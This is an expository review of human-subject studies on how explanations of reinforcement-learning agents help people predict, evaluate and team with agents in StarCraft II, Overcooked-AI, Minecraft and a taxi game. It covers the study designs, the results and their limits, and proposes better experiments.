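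## Tests in strategy games and human-agent teams

Explanations helped people predict a StarCraft II agent's actions in a 2020 study, but they helped less when people had to play alongside an agent. In a cooking game, explanations made no significant difference to the score. In Minecraft, slower players got faster with short messages, but explanations slowed down the faster players.

### Watching and answering

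In early studies of explanations for game-playing RL agents, people watched recordings and answered questions. For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020), Madumal, Miller and colleagues showed 120 online workers clips of an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II. The agent could take four actions, including building supply depots and building barracks.

Their explanations came from a causal graph. Its nodes are quantities in the game, such as the number of supply depots or army units, and its arrows show which quantities affect others when the agent takes a certain action. The researchers drew the arrows by hand and used regression models to estimate the size of each effect while the agent trained. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from depots to army units to destroyed enemies. It can also explain why the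 agent didn't build barracks instead. In one example, the agent has one supply depot and would need three before barracks became the better choice, so the program explains that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemies.

Participants asked "why" and "why not" questions about five clips and read the answers. They then watched eight new clips without explanations and predicted the agent's next action, scoring two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know". Each group had 30 people.

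| What participants saw with the first clips | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.53 |
| A statement of which quantity the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| A causal explanation with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| A causal explanation | 10.90 |

People given causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the simple statement (p = 0.034). People without explanations scored little more than 8, the score for answering "I don't know" eight times. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the scores came to 68% correct answers with causal explanations and 53% without any. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

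The causal graph describes how the game works, and its arrows would be the same for an agent with a different policy. Participants may therefore have learned which buildings lead to a strong army, and predicted that a sensible player would build them. That knowledge would help them play StarCraft II, but it wouldn't help them anticipate an agent's bad habits.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, built a much simpler strategy game so that all participants would consider the same decisions. An RL agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants and has to attack one of them at each decision. The 124 participants had no training in AI. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted what the agent would do and then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, another saw both, and a control group saw neither.

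Reward bars divide the agent's forecast into parts. The agent estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward it expects after taking that action. In this game, the Q-value is a sum over six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or to friendly ones:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c is the type of reward. Suppose attacking a large fort has a value of 120 for harm to enemies and −90 for harm to friends, while attacking a small fort has values of 70 and −20. The totals are 30 and 50, so the agent attacks the small fort. The totals alone don't explain the choice, but the bars show that the agent gave up a larger gain because it expected more harm to its friends.

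At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). But each group had only about 31 people, so an explanation that helped on its own could easily have missed significance. When Anderson and colleagues combined the groups, people who had seen reward bars described the agent better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). All eight participants who noticed that the agent was too cautious about harming its friends in future had seen reward bars.

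The predictions were much less consistent. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate group and people with neither were the most accurate. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A control participant correctly guessed this simple rule, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined, although participants had eight minutes for most decisions.

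### Deciding when an agent should play

After this study, the Oregon State University researchers tried to help people with the more practical question of when to let an agent play for them. A player who can predict an agent's next move may still not know whether the move is good. To delegate well, she needs to know in which situations the agent plays better than she does.

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted a procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s to review training exercises. It has seven steps:

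| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A facilitator explains the rules of the review and the game |
| 2 | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve |
| 3 | The participant says what should happen in the next few rounds |
| 4 | She watches those rounds and says what did happen |
| 5 | She says why she thinks it happened, then sees the agent's explanation |
| 6 | She says whether she would let the agent make such decisions for her, and what she would change |
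| 7 | After repeating steps 3 to 6 for the whole game, she judges what went well and badly overall |

Participants reviewed an agent in a custom StarCraft II game called Tug of War, in which two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who then fight without further orders. The agent plans by building a tree of possible purchases, the opponent's likely replies and the resulting game states. Its explanation shows part of this tree, so participants could check the agent's forecasts against what happened next. One participant noticed that the agent kept preparing for an attack at the bottom of the map when the attack came at the top.

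To test whether the forecasts were useful, Dodge and colleagues gave 11 people the tree and another 11 only its first level, which lists the agent's possible actions and their estimated values. Those with the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. But in an earlier study with 11 people, some participants were certain that the agent was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two states ahead.

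The review procedure had its strongest result in a later experiment, which Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarise in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. Experienced players of strategy games searched for 10 flaws in the agent's reasoning. All of them had the explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others (p < 0.0001). The procedure also increased the share of reports that were correct, so the difference wasn't only that people report more problems when they have to answer questions about every decision.

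Everyone in the StarCraft II test by Wu and colleagues had the same explanations, so the experiment tested the procedure and not the explanations. It also did not test delegation, because people could not choose whether they or the agent played each game. Suppose an agent wins 80% of games on open maps and 30% on narrow ones, while a player wins 50% on either. If half the maps are open, always delegating wins 55% of games, never delegating wins 50%, and delegating only on open maps wins 65%. Researchers could let people choose who plays each game and measure how close they come to 65%.

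Some more recent work measures less. In *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024) studied teams of four siege tanks in the same StarCraft II test environment that Wu and colleagues used. Their program condenses a battle of 254 time steps into a short list of actions, such as moving north and then attacking enemy 1. People watched videos with and without these summaries, then rated how clear and useful the summaries were and how satisfied they were with them. Overall agreement was 86.67% for the simpler of two scenarios and 83.33% for the other.

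The ratings suggest that people found the summaries easy to follow. But Wai and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict what the tanks would do or to fight alongside them, and they do not report how many people answered. The summaries also describe what the tanks did without explaining why, so a person could find a summary clear and still not know when the tanks would retreat.

### Cooking with an agent that announces its next task

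People who play alongside an agent have to use its explanations while playing the game themselves. In a study by Fernandes and Sardinha, a person and an RL agent shared a kitchen in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game often used to test human-agent teamwork. They put onions in pots, collected the finished soup and served it. A counter in the middle of the kitchen made it easy for them to get in each other's way.

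The agent has a hierarchical policy with two levels. A manager chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as fetching an onion or serving soup, and a worker then chooses the individual movements. The explanation is the manager's choice written as a sentence, such as "Now I'll serve soup". Unlike a rationalization, it describes a choice that directs the agent's movements.

The manager chooses again at every time step, and eight students who tried an early version could not keep up with the messages. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore limited the messages to useful moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent switched to a new subtask. They also left at least six seconds between messages. One group saw each message at the bottom of the screen for four seconds, another heard a computer voice read it, and a control group got no messages.

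The 38 participants played four 80-second sessions. They rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 84% played at least weekly.

| Messages | People | Average score | Improvement per session | Bond with the agent, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 125.0 | 4.6 points | 4.65 |
| Text | 14 | 112.9 | 8.0 points | 4.26 |
| Spoken | 10 | 116.0 | 11.2 points | 3.23 |
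| Text and spoken groups combined | 24 | 114.2 | 9.3 points | |

People who got messages scored about 11 points lower than the control group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 points lower to 4 points higher. People who got messages improved about twice as fast as the control group, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). Its interval runs from 0.7 points per session slower to 10.3 points per session faster.

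Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to an agent even if they don't raise scores immediately. But the groups with messages may have improved faster because they started much lower. If the average scores cover all four sessions, the fitted lines rise from about 118 points in the first session to 132 in the last for the control group, and from about 100 to 128 for the groups with messages. By these estimates, the groups with messages still hadn't caught up by the end.

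The messages may have distracted people until they got used to them. Or the groups with messages may have happened to include weaker players, or had bad luck in the first session, in which case they would probably have caught up somewhat anyway. A practice session without messages would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, as would more sessions. If both groups' trends continued, people with messages would overtake the control group in the fifth session, but players usually improve more slowly as they approach their best possible score.

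The text group may not show much about text messages, because several of its members did not notice them until the later sessions. One noticed them only in the last session, which was also that person's best. Everyone in the audio group heard the messages.

The clearest result was for the bond people felt with the agent, which the audio group rated 1.4 points lower than the control group and 1.0 point lower than the text group. The overall difference between groups (p = 0.003) remained significant after correction for the study's 13 rating scales. Fernandes and Sardinha think that people hear a spoken intention as a promise, and the agent often didn't do what it had announced. It might say it was fetching an onion and then choose another subtask a moment later. One participant in the text group complained that the agent repeatedly announced one task and then did another.

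The audio group had only 10 people, so other causes are possible. The voice came from each participant's own browser and may have sounded unpleasant on some computers. But the complaint is about a real weakness of these explanations, because a message can accurately report what the agent intends now but poorly predict what it will do in three seconds, which is what a teammate needs to know.

### Novices and experts in Minecraft

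The gamers in the cooking study may have had little to learn from messages about onions. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) found that explanations affected faster and slower players differently. "Ad hoc" means that the teammates have not worked together before. In their experiment, a person and an agent built a house in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them. The agent could gather materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build.

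Two small decision trees controlled the agent. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's action. The researchers designed the trees by hand as a substitute for learned policies, so the experiment tests ways of presenting a policy rather than a method for explaining RL.

All 30 participants had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Each built the house alone and then three times with the agent. The three builds with the agent, in random order, had no explanation, a short phrase giving the agent's current status, or an on-screen decision tree that highlighted the branch in use. The score was the time the team took to finish.

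Paleja and colleagues noticed that the solo building times fell into two clusters. They called the 13 slower players novices and the 17 faster ones experts.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Short status phrase | Faster than with no explanation | Slower with explanations than without |
| Decision tree | No benefit, and slower than with the phrase | Slower with explanations than without |
| Information about both trees instead of one | No significant difference | Slower |

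The expert result combines both kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show that the phrase alone slowed experts down. Paleja and colleagues think experts could already guess what a cooperative agent would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. Experts were delayed further when they saw information about both trees, which fits this account.

Every difference in the table was significant at the 0.05 level except the two where novices gained no benefit. But the researchers divided the players after seeing the data, and the groups were small (13 and 17 people). They based the division on solo times recorded before the teamwork, which makes it more credible than one based on the team results. A new study should set the dividing line in advance and include true beginners, since 20 hours is enough to learn the controls and basic rules.

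In a separate experiment, 48 people watched a recording of the agent and a player at work and answered questions whenever it stopped. The decision tree and the phrase both helped them understand how the agent made decisions, but only the tree significantly helped them predict its behaviour. Yet the tree gave novices no benefit when they had to build a house at the same time. The two experiments had different participants, so they can't show whether the people who predicted best also built fastest.

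Both novices and experts judged an agent with a decision tree to be more intelligent and a better teammate than one without explanations, even though the explanations probably slowed the experts down.

### Advice without time pressure

People have more time for an explanation when the game doesn't advance until they act. In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to play a taxi driver looking for passengers in a city of 20 by 20 squares. At each step, an agent predicted where passengers would be and used an RL policy to recommend a move, which the player could follow or ignore.

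The study compared two kinds of explanation. Everyone received advice with explanations in both halves, so the study doesn't show whether explaining advice is better than just giving it. One kind, ADESSE, was a map coloured by the demand for taxis, with an arrow in every square showing what the agent would recommend there. Darker arrows marked squares where the choice of move mattered more. Players could also see a list of the factors behind each prediction. The other kind, made with a standard method called LIME, was a set of five maps showing how much each type of input influenced the advice. Each person made 12 moves with each kind, and half the players started with ADESSE.

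People chose faster with ADESSE, averaging 38.8 seconds per move compared with 52.8 (p = 0.007), assuming the unreported unit is seconds. Their average reward was also higher, at 98.2 compared with 90.2, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.080), with a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 17 points. The abstract mentions the higher reward without this qualification.

If the gain is real, better understanding might not be the cause. ADESSE's arrows show the recommended move from every square, so a player can see where following the agent's advice would take her several moves ahead. The LIME maps explain only the current recommendation. A fairer test of the explanations would give the arrows to both groups and to a third group that gets no explanation.

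### Seconds to read

In these studies, people had anything from four seconds to eight minutes to use an explanation.

| Study | Time with an explanation | Did the task wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Up to 8 minutes for most decisions, including the prediction | Yes |
| Dodge and colleagues, second study | 2 minutes per explanation | Yes |
| Schleibaum and colleagues | About 39 or 53 seconds per move, on average | Yes |
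| Paleja and colleagues, building task | As long as the player chose to look | No |
| Fernandes and Sardinha, text group | 4 seconds on the screen | No |

Even a one-sentence explanation may be too long to read in a real-time battle. "I observed enemy 2 losing health, so I attack enemy 2" has 11 words and takes almost three seconds to read at four words a second. Three marines firing together could kill an enemy in that time, as in the earlier example of focus fire, so the player may learn which enemy to attack too late to help much. She would understand two words, "Attacking 2", or a marker above the target in time to join the attack.

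A player also has to look away from the battle to read. Speech avoids this problem, but a listener can't skip a message or go back to it later. In the cooking game, ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between text and speech, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Whether a live message is worth the interruption depends on how often it tells the player something useful. If p is the chance that it does, g is the time she then saves and c is the time she spends reading, the average gain per message is

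p × g − c.

Suppose useful information saves a Minecraft player 10 seconds. A status phrase takes 1 second to read and is useful to a novice one time in five, so it saves her 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 second on average. An expert can usually guess what the phrase says, so it helps him only one time in 20 and he loses half a second on average. A decision tree takes 4 seconds to read, so even if it helps the novice one time in four, she loses 1.5 seconds on average. These invented numbers reproduce the pattern that Paleja and colleagues found, without assuming that experts are worse at understanding explanations.

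Differences in skill also make small gains hard to detect. In the Minecraft experiment, how fast people built alone was strongly related to how fast they built with the agent (p < 0.001). Comparing each person's times across conditions removed much of this variation. The cooking study compared different people, and scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 21 points, twice the difference between people with messages and those without. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 60 people in each of two groups.

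A skill test beforehand could reduce that number. If its correlation with the final score is r, adjusting for it leaves 1 − r² of the original variance. With r = 0.7, about 30 people per group would be enough. The test would also let researchers recruit equal numbers of novices and experts and test them separately. Asking people how experienced they are may not work as well. In the StarCraft II study by Madumal and colleagues, self-rated experience was unrelated to how well people predicted the agent.

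### Before play or during it

A briefing before play takes no reading time during the game, but the player has to remember it and recognise when it applies. It suits facts that stay true from one game to the next. For example, if an agent never reacts to an enemy that has moved out of sight, a player can learn this in advance and keep watch herself. Repeating this fact during each battle would only distract her.

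Live messages suit facts that she can't know in advance, such as which of three enemies her teammate is about to attack. Such a message helps only if she doesn't already know what it tells her, can still change what she does, and can rely on the agent to follow through. The cooking agent often didn't follow through. Fernandes and Sardinha propose a manager that commits to a subtask for longer, which would make its messages more useful. But an agent that sticks to a plan after the situation has changed may cook worse, so researchers would need to check its score as well.

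| What the player needs to know | Better time to explain it |
|---|---|
| The agent's lasting habits and faults | Before play |
| What the agent is about to do | During play, in a few words or with a marker |
| Why it made a complicated decision | Before play, with a recording she can pause |
| That it is in a situation it handles badly | Before play, with a short warning when the situation arises |

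A novice may forget much of a long briefing because she doesn't yet know which details matter, and short messages can remind her. An expert probably needs fewer reminders. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, so that people who need more information can get it and the others aren't overwhelmed. This works best when the game can pause. In a fast battle, it may be too late by the time a player notices she is confused and asks.

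None of these studies gave one group information before play and another group the same information during play. A direct test could use four groups: one with a briefing before play, one with live messages, one with both and one with neither. The agent would have one lasting fault, such as ignoring enemies that have moved out of sight, but its choice of target would vary from battle to battle. Both the briefing and the messages would describe the fault, but only the messages could include the agent's next target. If the reasoning above is right, the briefing should help most in preventing losses caused by the fault, and live messages should help most in getting players to shoot at the same enemy as their teammates. Experts should gain less than novices from the messages, and might do better without them.
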